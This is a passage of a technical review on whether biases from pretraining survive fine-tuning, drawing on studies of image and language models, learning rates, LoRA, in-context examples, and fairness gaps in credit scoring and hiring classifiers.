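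| Bias from pretraining | Fine-tuning data | After retraining the last layer | After retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Remained | Remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly across classes | Partly remained | Removed |
| People pictured with dogs but not cats | Cats and dogs without people | Remained | Remained |
| Old men and young women | Women only, half of them young | Remained | Remained |
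| Old men and young women | Equal numbers in all four groups | Remained | Remained |
| Chain pattern and yellow circle | Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Remained | Remained |

Biases that the fine-tuning data did not cover survived both methods, as expected from the gradient argument. That argument does not explain the result for the balanced faces, because gender did vary in those pictures. One possibility is that a yellow square is easy to separate from the rest of a picture, while cues for gender and age overlap in features such as hair and skin. The gradient steps also shrink as p approaches y, so once a network classifies its training faces correctly, further training changes it little, even if it still uses gender.

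These are old image models. When the whole network was retrained, the other architectures that Salman and colleagues tried were less affected by the yellow square than ResNet-18 was. The amount of bias that transferred did not depend on how many dog pictures had carried the square. The last-layer result still has a close equivalent in lending. A lender can use a frozen language model to turn each application into a list of numbers and train only a small regression on them. The regression can then use only the features that pretraining produced.

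### What survives in language models

Language models also keep much of their internal structure through later training. Yahia and colleagues traced where stereotypes arise inside OLMo 2 1B (2025), Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024) and Llama 3.2 1B (2024). They added noise to the word for a group, such as a nationality, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original internal signals one point at a time and measured how much of the preference returned.

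One test transferred signals between the base and post-trained versions of a model. Signals from the base version restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as the post-trained version's own signals did, and the reverse also worked. The strength of the preferences changed after post-training, but not in a consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

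*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compared how pretraining and fine-tuning data influence a model's cognitive biases. The researchers took OLMo-7B (2024) and T5-11B (2020), which had developed different biases after instruction training, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (both 2023) that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

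In the same work, a tendency that was almost invisible before fine-tuning appeared after it, so running the earlier model can give a misleading measure of the pretrained prior. One test measured whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, on a scale from −1 to 1. For valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction training and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32.

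Neither experiment used an organisation's records. General instruction data rarely bear on stereotypes or errors of judgement, so training on them was unlikely to change these biases. Training on records that repeatedly contradict a bias would be a harder test of whether it persists. The section on hiring covers such tests for occupational bias.

### Small steps and short training

The coastal lender's records include seasonal workers, so gradient descent changes the model's predictions for them, but the change may be too small. In the regression above, suppose the lender has records of five gig workers who had no late payments and all repaid. The model predicts a 20% risk for each, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each record lowers the weight on gig work by 0.02. After three passes through the records, the weight falls from 1.2 to about 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would still be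 about 1.17.

More passes would fix this, but the learning rate also affects what the model retains from its earlier training once fine-tuning is long enough. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) showed this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 (both 2025), on conversations at a range of learning rates. Among models that fitted the training data equally well, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal signals had moved further from those of the original model.

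This happens because doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the movement away from the pretrained features but less than doubles the improvement in fit. For example, suppose a small step improves the fit by 10 units and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step twice as large improves it by 15 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. The larger step rotates the features a third more per unit of improvement. Rofin and colleagues found the same effect in a toy network with 100 features. With small steps, the network fitted the new task but kept many pretrained features that the task did not need, and it lost more of those features with large steps.

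Two models can therefore fit the coastal lender's records equally well and still give different scores to an applicant unlike anyone on file. The training error would not show which model relied more on pretraining.

Smaller fine-tuning steps help preserve what a model learned in pretraining, but only up to a point. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers pretrained tiny models (6 million weights) on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of accuracy. Smaller steps reduced the loss of English, but below a certain step size, halving it doubled the number of steps needed without preserving any more English.

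Stopping early also favours the prior, as the five gig workers show. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested this by adding passes through the data until results on separate examples stopped improving. This raised accuracy by 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points in versions of Qwen and LLaMA with 7 to 14 billion weights. The gain is small, but their standard training was probably already fairly long. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the prior rather than learning difficult patterns.

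For the coastal lender, it may be best to fine-tune in small steps, with enough of them for the model to learn the low default rate of seasonal workers without losing general knowledge that the records do not contradict. That knowledge can help with the local task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general text into fine-tuning for models with 150 million weights. The models learned the new task as well as if they had received up to 1.87 times as much task data.

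### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so many organisations use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction alongside them. A layer of the model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. LoRA adds a correction that consists of two thin tables, A and B:

> output = Wx + A(Bx)

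B reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and A expands those numbers to the size of the output. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction holds 65,536. That correction depends on only eight combinations of the input numbers in each layer, and training determines which eight. When Bx is zero, the layer's output is the same as before fine-tuning, which is the case for at least 4,088 of the 4,096 independent directions in which the input can vary.

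One would expect more of the prior to survive under this restriction. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on instruction training in which models trained with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained predictions than fully fine-tuned models did, but fitted the new data less closely.

But the learning rate may explain much of the difference in forgetting between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023) with both methods. When each method used the rate at which it learned the new task best, LoRA generally forgot less. Across all the rates tried, however, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that learned at least as much and forgot less. Higher LoRA ranks also balanced learning and forgetting better than lower ones. These results are for full fine-tuning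 with the same optimiser (the rule for computing steps) as in pretraining.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on classifying unsafe prompts, using learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. However, LoRA scored 3.4 percentage points lower than it did at its best learning rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower than at its best. LoRA's poorly chosen rate could therefore account for the whole gap.

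Most of these experiments measured how well a model keeps its general abilities or learns a new task. None tested whether LoRA makes a model keep a wrong base rate that local records contradict. Algebraically, this is plausible when a model must learn many local exceptions with a low rank. A single exception, such as the seasonal workers' low default rate, should fit within a rank of 8.

### Patterns that pretraining makes easy to use

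Local records often support several explanations equally well. Suppose nearly all of the coastal lender's reliable borrowers have steady work histories and return to the same employer each summer. A model could learn to rely on either fact, and pretraining affects which one it uses.

One reason is that the update rule changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and some features inside a network produce stronger signals than others. Suppose two signals always appear together, one with a strength of 3 and the other with a strength of 1. Training changes their weights in a ratio of 3 to 1. Each signal contributes its weight times its strength to the score, so the contributions added by training are in a ratio of 9 to 1. The model learns to rely mostly on the stronger signal, although both are equally predictive in the records.

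In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. They then tested which rule each version had learned, using sentences on which the two rules gave different answers. Versions with little pretraining already represented the grammatical features but still favoured the superficial rule. More pretraining shifted them towards the grammatical rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a similar finding by Lovering and colleagues (2021), that a feature's influence after fine-tuning depended on how easy it was to extract from the pretrained model and how strongly the fine-tuning data supported it.

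This effect can help a lender when the familiar pattern also holds locally, but it does harm when the decision depends on a local fact, such as the cannery's practice of rehiring the same people.

### Records that contradict pretrained knowledge

A fine-tuned model can also fail on examples it was trained on. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models until the training error levelled off, then tested them on the training examples, each rewritten as a multiple-choice question. On average, the models failed consistently on 15.3% of the examples.

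The researchers identified conflict with pretraining as one of five causes. They looked for questions that the original model answered wrongly with high confidence, trained it further on reference texts about those subjects, and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on four public tests rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The extra texts may have just taught the models the answers, so the gain does not prove that conflict was the obstacle.

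Missing knowledge seems to have been a larger problem. When Xue and colleagues gave the models extra texts to fill gaps in their knowledge of medicine, law and finance, accuracy rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points. The tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that override does not explain every persistent error. Contradictory labels in the training data also caused errors, and a lender's files may well contain similar borrowers with opposite outcomes.

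*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a more severe failure. Models had to reason from a premise in the prompt. When the premise added new information, accuracy was between 60% and 75%, and fine-tuning raised it to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, and fine-tuning barely helped.

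This task is harder than learning a local default rate, because the model has to set aside what it knows for one question and then reason from the opposite. A lender's records contradict the model's prior directly, and they contain the same kind of answer the model will later have to give. Hegselmann and colleagues' older test with scrambled column names is closer to the lender's case, and in that test enough training examples did overcome misleading general knowledge.

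### Examples in the prompt

In-context examples can only change how a model uses what it has already learned, and their effect ends with the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested whether such examples can reverse the meaning of a label. The prompts contained up to eight examples with swapped labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "NEG" and negative ones "POS". Eight frozen models with 1 to 12 billion weights each labelled new texts using these prompts.

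In Krishna Kumar's accuracy results for short film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) gave the reversed label 10% of the time with no examples, 13% with one swapped example, 31% with four and 53% with eight. The base version reached 63%. A model that had fully adopted the reversal would have been at about 90%. Krishna Kumar also reports that the models never adopted the reversed meaning, with an override rate of exactly zero. That rate is misleading because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do.

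None of the models switched completely to the reversed labels on the film reviews, but several went more than halfway, and the share of reversed labels was usually still rising at eight examples. Others hardly moved, such as Gemma 3 4B (2025), which gave the reversed label for only 18% of the short reviews. The models strongly resisted a few examples, but the results don't show how they would respond to a longer prompt. Krishna Kumar suggests fine-tuning for tasks that need unusual label meanings but did not test it.

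*Just Because You Can, Doesn't Mean You Should* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning. The data were generated from a simple formula with ten inputs, so GPT-4o mini (2024) could not have seen the records and had no useful general knowledge about them. Always predicting the average gave a mean error of 1.53. Without fine-tuning, the model's error was 0.92 with 10 examples in the prompt and 0.93 with 500. Fine-tuning on 4,000 rows reduced it to 0.12, close to the 0.08 of a linear regression.

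The researchers then made changes that should not matter and measured how much the mean error moved in either direction. Renaming the variables, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the frozen model's error by up to 82%. After fine-tuning, the same renaming changed the error by only about 2%, which in one of the two datasets was barely distinguishable from random variation between runs. But switching from sentences to JSON, a structured data format, changed the fine-tuned model's error by 24%, compared with 6% to 8% for the frozen model on the same data.

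These percentages make the fine-tuned model look worse than it was because its initial error was so small. A 24% change in an error of 0.12 is about 0.03, whereas the 82% change for the frozen model was about 0.7. The measure can also hide instability, since the mean error may stay the same if half the predictions improve and half get worse. A lender would need to compare each applicant's score before and after the change.

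The variable names in this experiment were neutral in both versions, so the results measure how sensitive the model is to wording, not stereotypes. A fine-tuned model could be unaffected by a change from "X0" to "First_Variable" and still rely heavily on the word "seasonal".

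## Credit scoring and gaps between groups

A fine-tuned credit model can treat two groups differently for two reasons. It may keep a stereotype from pretraining that the lender's records do not support, as the coastal lender's model does when it scores reliable seasonal workers near the national default rate. Or it may learn discrimination from the records themselves. If loan officers spent years turning away seasonal workers who would have repaid, a model trained on those decisions will, if it learns them well, turn such workers away too.

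More training on a lender's own records tends to weaken a stereotype from pretraining, but it strengthens discrimination learned from those records. To interpret a gap between groups, a lender therefore needs to compare it with the gap in the model's predictions before fine-tuning and the gap that a plain statistical model learns from the same records.

### What frozen models assume about groups

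In an early test, *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year in Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. Without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, the model correctly identified 84% of the men who earned that much but only 36% of the women, an equal opportunity gap of 0.483. Removing the sex column reduced the gap only to 0.273, probably because other columns, such as one that lists people as husbands or wives, still indicated sex.

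Newer models can have gaps just as large. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, ran a similar test on Adult with frozen models from 2025. The gap was 0.492 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.316 for GPT-5 and 0.142 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Mortgage applications give more direct evidence about lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen models on 8,373 real US applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model saw every application twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly white area with similar incomes, while the applicant's own finances stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) denied the original version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of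 the altered versions. Mistral 7B (2024) showed almost no difference in decisions.

The models also produced reasons that had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 8B's output listed poor collateral more often for the minority neighbourhood, although the loan was the same size relative to the property. This also matters legally because US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. The prompts had no credit scores because the public data omit them. A model with less financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood, so the effect could be smaller with a full loan file.

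The direction of the bias varies between studies. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. But in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a version of Mistral was more confident in approving Black applicants than white ones at low credit scores. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested loan approval and two other tasks for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial biases favoured minority groups. A lender therefore has to measure the prior of the model it plans to use, with prompts close to its own.

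### Fine-tuning on income records

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the full training portion of Adult. In the text, they report an equal opportunity gap of 0.071 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.123 for a small neural network trained on the same records. But their detailed results list the fine-tuned model's gap as 0.137, which matches the separate rates they give for men (61%) and women (48%). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of 0.195. Whether the correct figure is 0.071 or 0.137, fine-tuning removed most of the original gap and brought the language model into the range of ordinary methods.

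In the abstract, Liu and colleagues state that the gap after fine-tuning is still larger than in traditional models, but in the section on fine-tuning they call the results comparable and sometimes significantly better. Their numbers mostly support the second claim. In the same tests on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the fine-tuned model's gap between Black defendants and others was 0.148, compared with about 0.20 for both traditional models. On a German credit dataset its gap was larger than theirs, but none of the methods did much better than guessing there.

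The separate predictions for men and women are more informative than the gap between them. The table shows how many people each model classed as high earners in the Adult dataset.

| Model | Men classed as high earners | Women classed as high earners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, frozen, no examples | 46.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 26.9% | 7.9% |
| Random forest | 26.9% | 7.5% |
| Small neural network | 25.0% | 8.1% |

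The frozen model's main error was to overestimate how many men are well paid, and fine-tuning corrected this almost exactly. About two-thirds of the fall in the equal opportunity gap came from correctly identifying fewer high-earning men, and the rest from correctly identifying more high-earning women. On this dataset, fine-tuning appears to have replaced the model's assumption about how many men and women are well paid. The remaining gap is roughly the same as in ordinary models trained on the same records, so there is little reason to attribute it to pretraining.

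Examples in the prompt had a weaker effect. With 50 in-context examples, the frozen model's gap was 0.271. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of those examples, the gap fell to 0.037, but accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men. The model then classed 40% of women and 55% of men as high earners. The reversed labels marked most women in the examples as high earners, and a larger share of women than of men, so a model that simply followed the examples would have classed a larger share of women as high earners. GPT-3.5 still favored men, which suggests that it continued to rely partly on its prior. Reversing labels can also be used more generally to test what a model relies on.

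### Why failed resampling is weak evidence

Liu and colleagues also changed the mix of records before fine-tuning, either by repeating records from the smaller group or by dropping some from the larger one. On the Adult dataset, repeating women's records raised the fine-tuned model's gap from 0.137 to 0.226, and dropping men's records raised it slightly, to 0.143. Both changes reduced the random forest's gap. If the language model's gap came from the records, these changes should have reduced it too, so the model may still have been relying on its prior.

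There are other explanations. The change of 0.089 may be noise, since the fine-tuned model's gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.098. Resampling was also unreliable for the small neural network, which had no pretraining. Dropping men's records raised that network's gap from 0.123 to 0.206.

Resampling that duplicates every woman's record also leaves the share of women who are high earners unchanged. If 100 of 1,000 women in the records are high earners, duplication gives 200 of 2,000, which is still 10%. A model that learned the data perfectly would predict the same rate for women before and after. A better test of whether a prior has survived would be to change the relationship between sex and income in the training records and check whether the predictions change to match.

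### Six tasks with newer models

Li and colleagues made a larger comparison using Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit customers, some of whom defaulted. They measured two gaps on each dataset, for a total of six tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B (both 2024) on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The table gives the equal opportunity gaps. The column for plain models averages four conventional methods with no bias correction.

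| Task | Plain models | GPT-4o mini, frozen, no examples | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, by sex | 0.011 | 0.194 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Credit default, by age | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Income, by sex | 0.096 | 0.179 | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| Income, by race | 0.077 | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 0.221 | 0.149 | 0.199 | 0.060 |
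| Reoffending, by race | 0.236 | 0.778 | 0.618 | 0.117 |

The credit result for sex is the clearest case of local data replacing a stereotype. Among people who would repay, the frozen model treated men and women very differently. The records gave almost no support for this difference, and it disappeared after fine-tuning. For reoffending, fine-tuning increased GPT-4o mini's gap between the sexes from 0.149 to 0.199, close to the plain models' 0.221, so the model seems to have learned a gap from the records.

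In predicting reoffending, the gap between racial groups looks like a case of pretrained knowledge overriding local data. Fine-tuning moved GPT-4o mini's gap less than a third of the way from the frozen model's figure to that of the plain models. The fine-tuned model was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the plain models, so it had learned the task in general. COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, has fewer than 5,000 training records, compared with 24,000 for the credit data, so the local evidence had less weight. People have also written a great deal about COMPAS and race, which may have given the model an unusually strong prior.

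Qwen2.5-7B learned from the same records and had a gap of only 0.117, so the records alone cannot explain GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.618. But Qwen's other scores suggest that it predicted no reoffending for most defendants, and a model that gives nearly everyone the favourable answer will have a small gap regardless of the associations it has learned. Li and colleagues used a single split of the data for fine-tuning and repeated only the testing, so their results do not show how much the gap would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning.

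Li and colleagues changed the training records to weaken the correlation between race and outcome, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the changed data. Its gap on COMPAS fell from 0.618 to 0.051 with almost no loss in predictive performance, so the model's prior could be shifted. This intervention is more useful than the resampling in the GPT-3.5 study because it changes the pattern that the model learns.

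Fine-tuning on data corrected in this way gave equal opportunity gaps 54% smaller on average than prompting with 16 examples, and accuracy was 11% higher. Its advantage over conventional models was much smaller. When those models were also corrected for bias, the fine-tuned language models were not significantly fairer in any of 18 comparisons, and they predicted significantly better in nine of 24. On this evidence, a lender with thousands of complete records has little reason to choose a language model for fairness.

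### How balanced test sets flatter a model

Earlier studies had reported good results from prompting alone. Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to test sets that, unlike real populations, had equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of high and low earners within each group.

Suppose a model gives a favourable decision to 60% of the people who merit one and 10% of the people who do not, with the same rates for men and women. If 30% of men and 10% of women merit the decision, the model favours 25% of men and 15% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points. On a balanced test set where half of each group merit it, the same model favours 35% of both groups and the gap disappears.

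Li and colleagues tested this with frozen GPT-4o mini on Adult, using 512 people at a time. Moving from a balanced sample to a random one raised the gap in favourable decisions by an average of 138%, and the equal opportunity gap by 50%. The second increase is harder to interpret because the equal opportunity gap covers only people who merit the favourable decision, so changing how many of them are in the sample shouldn't alter it systematically. It hardly changed for sex, going from 0.093 to 0.089. It rose from 0.090 to 0.172 for race, but a random sample of 512 contains few high earners from the smaller racial group, and random error tends to make the gap look larger because Li and colleagues ignore its sign.

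### Loan data from three countries

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States, each with 614 to 1,451 applicants. The models included versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (both 2024) and two versions of FinMA (2023), which its developers had fine-tuned on financial tasks. The researchers did not train any of the models on the local loans, but put up to eight examples in the prompt. They wrote each applicant's details in several formats, including JSON, HTML and ordinary sentences.

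With no examples and the data in JSON, none of the models beat a logistic regression. Many gave nearly every applicant the same answer. Adding examples improved the predictions, though most of the gain came from the first two, and had no consistent effect on fairness. Some sentence-like formats gave both better predictions and larger gaps between men and women. With eight examples, the equal opportunity gap on the Ghanaian data exceeded 0.10 in some formats.

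In the JSON test without examples, a baseline that answered at random had an equal opportunity gap of 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the US data, while the largest gap for any language model was 0.17. Chance alone could produce larger gaps than the models showed, so the test sets were evidently too small to show whether one model or format was fairer than another. A gap of zero does not show fairness either, since a model that approves everyone or no one always has a gap of zero.

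One of the two FinMA models, FinMA-7B-full, had some of the largest gaps, and Azime and colleagues suggest that financial training may amplify historical bias, but their data are too noisy to establish this. Agarwal and colleagues had a much larger sample and included a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had fine-tuned for finance. The fine-tuned version's denial rate was on average 8.8 percentage points higher for minority neighbourhoods, compared with 12.0 points for the general version. It also cited credit history as a reason for denial more often in those neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. General financial training may therefore reduce a gap somewhat, but it cannot replace local data because it contains no information about how one lender's borrowers repay.

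### Equal decisions and unequal internal signals

A model can approve two groups at nearly the same rate while its internal signals still separate them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same finances, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The frozen, post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B (2025) approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions.

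Tripathy and Buckmann then recorded the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before it answered. They subtracted the state for the white name from the state for the Black name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. Even near its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the whole state.

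To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal states for 32 approved applicants with white names. In some of the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly every approval into a denial. Subtracting the scaled difference for rejected applicants with Black names rarely produced an approval.

The model can therefore distinguish the names by race, and an artificial signal based on that difference can change its decisions. It is less certain that the signal is a stereotype about creditworthiness. The signal was forty times the average difference between the names, far more than any change of name would produce. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group and found much weaker effects, but those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying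 them by forty produced a weaker signal. In Qwen2.5-14B (2024), the signal had the most effect on applicants with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma.

The study fine-tuned the model specifically to discriminate, lowering approvals for Black names while holding those for white names steady. This needed only 500 pairs of applications and 5,888 trainable weights, in a model with 12 billion, and the bias carried over to names outside the training set. Fine-tuning on a lender's records would not train the model to discriminate so directly, so the experiment suggests a risk of bias after ordinary fine-tuning but does not demonstrate it.

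If a lender's records show harsher past decisions on applicants with certain names, a model that already groups those names together could learn the pattern from a few cases and apply it to names the lender has never seen. A conventional model that treats each name as an arbitrary code could not do this.

A model that treats applicants equally by name may still treat them differently based on other cues. Tripathy and Buckmann found equal approvals by name in Llama 3.1 8B as well, but the same model denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods in all 15 of Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons. The two studies used different prompts, but a lender that tested only names could easily miss a bias based on neighbourhood.

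### When the records contain the discrimination

Checks for learned discrimination should start with the training labels. In the Ghanaian data, which came from a study of gender discrimination by banks, the label records whether the bank granted the loan, but the prompt asked the models who was likely to repay. A model trained on such labels learns to imitate the bank's decisions, including any discrimination in them.

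The usual measures can miss this completely. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the coastal lender's officers approved 40 of 100 seasonal workers and 80 of 100 others, and that a model trained on their decisions copies every one. The model's equal opportunity gap is zero when measured against the recorded decisions, because it approves everyone the officers approved, but 40 percentage points when measured against who would have repaid.

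Repayment is a better label, but repayment rates can still differ between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found higher default rates among Black borrowers and among men. Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The default rates cover only people who received loans, so they may not hold for all applicants. Still, a model fine-tuned on these records could learn a racial difference from them alone.

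*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two causes of such a difference between groups. In historical bias, structural discrimination has caused real differences in outcomes, while in measurement bias, outcomes are recorded incorrectly in the labels. In the paper's lending example, the trained model predicted actual repayment less accurately as measurement bias increased. Better data can correct measurement bias, but historical bias is harder to correct because a model can predict accurately and still pass on the effects of past discrimination.

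When a dataset leaves out risk factors, a difference in risk can look like a racial difference. In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a common type of home loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the racial differences in denials to observable risk factors such as credit scores and debt. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explain at least part of it. If a lender fine-tunes a model on denials but leaves out credit scores, the model can fit the whole difference only by using the remaining columns, and neighbourhood is an easy substitute.

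Override can be useful when the lender's records are unfair. If the frozen model treats men and women equally but the lender's past decisions did not, a prediction that stays near the model's prior is fairer than one that follows the records. Removing stereotypes from a model before fine-tuning would not protect it, because training on discriminatory decisions could put them back.

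## Hiring and stereotypes about occupations

A model that learned in pretraining to associate surgeons with men and nurses with women could bring that stereotype into an employer's recruitment system. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of what they named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that such stereotypes survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa (2019) on more than 400,000 online biographies to identify which of 28 occupations each person had. If a recruiter used such a classifier to search for surgeons, the results would omit any surgeon it misclassified as a nurse.

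### Stereotypes before and after fine-tuning

The researchers measured the pretrained stereotype with sentences such as "she is a nurse". RoBERTa can give a probability for each pronoun, both with the occupation visible and with it hidden. The measure is:

> log(P(she, nurse visible) / P(she, occupation hidden)) − log(P(he, nurse visible) / P(he, occupation hidden))

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3 when the occupation is hidden, and gives both 0.45 when "nurse" is visible. Seeing "nurse" multiplies the probability of "she" by 1.5 and that of "he" by 0.75, so the measure is log 1.5 − log 0.75, or 0.69. It is positive because the word shifts the model towards "she", even though the two pronouns end up equally likely.

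After fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues measured how often the classifier recognised people who had a given occupation. If it recognised 60 of 100 women surgeons and 78 of 100 men, the true-positive ratio would be 60/78, or 0.77. This is the equal opportunity gap written as a ratio. Here "women" means people whose biographies used "she", because the data don't record gender. The researchers deleted the pronouns before training, but indirect cues such as "mother" remained. The classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

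They then changed the pretrained model in several ways and fine-tuned it again. The table shows the correlation between the resulting pattern of bias across the 28 occupations and that of the unchanged model, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Change | Match before fine-tuning | Match after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, random starting weights | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise in the word representations | 0.29 | 0.90 |
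| Uniform noise in the word representations | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Debiasing algorithm at 50 times its normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers of men and women in each occupation's biographies | Not applicable | 0.94 |

The most informative case is the model without pretraining, which started with no stereotypes and ended with almost the same pattern of errors as the pretrained model. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce that pattern. Pretraining mainly improved accuracy, from 80.4% to 86.3%. Uniform noise changed the final pattern most, but it had barely changed the stereotypes before fine-tuning, so that result does not look like bias transfer either.

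A regression supported the same conclusion. The true-positive ratio was 6.5% higher in occupations where women's share of the biographies was 10 percentage points higher. A 0.3 decrease in the pretrained measure, about as much as the debiasing algorithm lowered it for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what bias transfer predicts. The regression is weaker evidence than the model with random weights. The biographies and much of the pretraining text both came from the web, so the share of women in the biographies may partly be a proxy for what RoBERTa had already learned.

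### Why rebalancing failed

Steed and colleagues equalised the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation by dropping some from whichever gender had more. This hardly changed the bias, which should have disappeared if the share of women explained it.

Both findings can be true because the share of women is only a proxy for how people write about an occupation. Suppose that women surgeons' biographies mention patient care more often than men's do, and that nurses' biographies mention it even more often. The classifier learns to associate "patient care" with nursing. Removing half of the male surgeons from the data raises the share of women but doesn't change the remaining biographies, so the women surgeons' biographies still look more like nurses' biographies than the men's do.

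Pretraining can also prevent this kind of correction from working. In a second task, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. When they removed every comment containing identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of false alarms (a correlation of 0.93), while the pattern vanished in a model that started from random weights (0.09). The remaining data contained nothing that could correct the pretrained association, just as records without gig workers cannot change the weight on gig work. The rebalancing results for the biographies cover only the pretrained model, so the text of the biographies alone may explain why rebalancing failed.

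The experiment is a weak test of override because the biographies and the pretraining text probably contained the same stereotypes, so removing one source left the other in place. An employer whose surgeons are mostly women has far fewer than 400,000 records, and its records contradict the prior.

### Stereotypes in prompted models

Occupational stereotypes do carry over when the model is only prompted. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested frozen versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral from 2023 and 2024. The models had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to. Some sentences were ambiguous, such as "the carpenter called the cleaner because she was late", while others had only one possible answer, such as "the cleaner thanked the carpenter and paid her", where "her" must be the carpenter.

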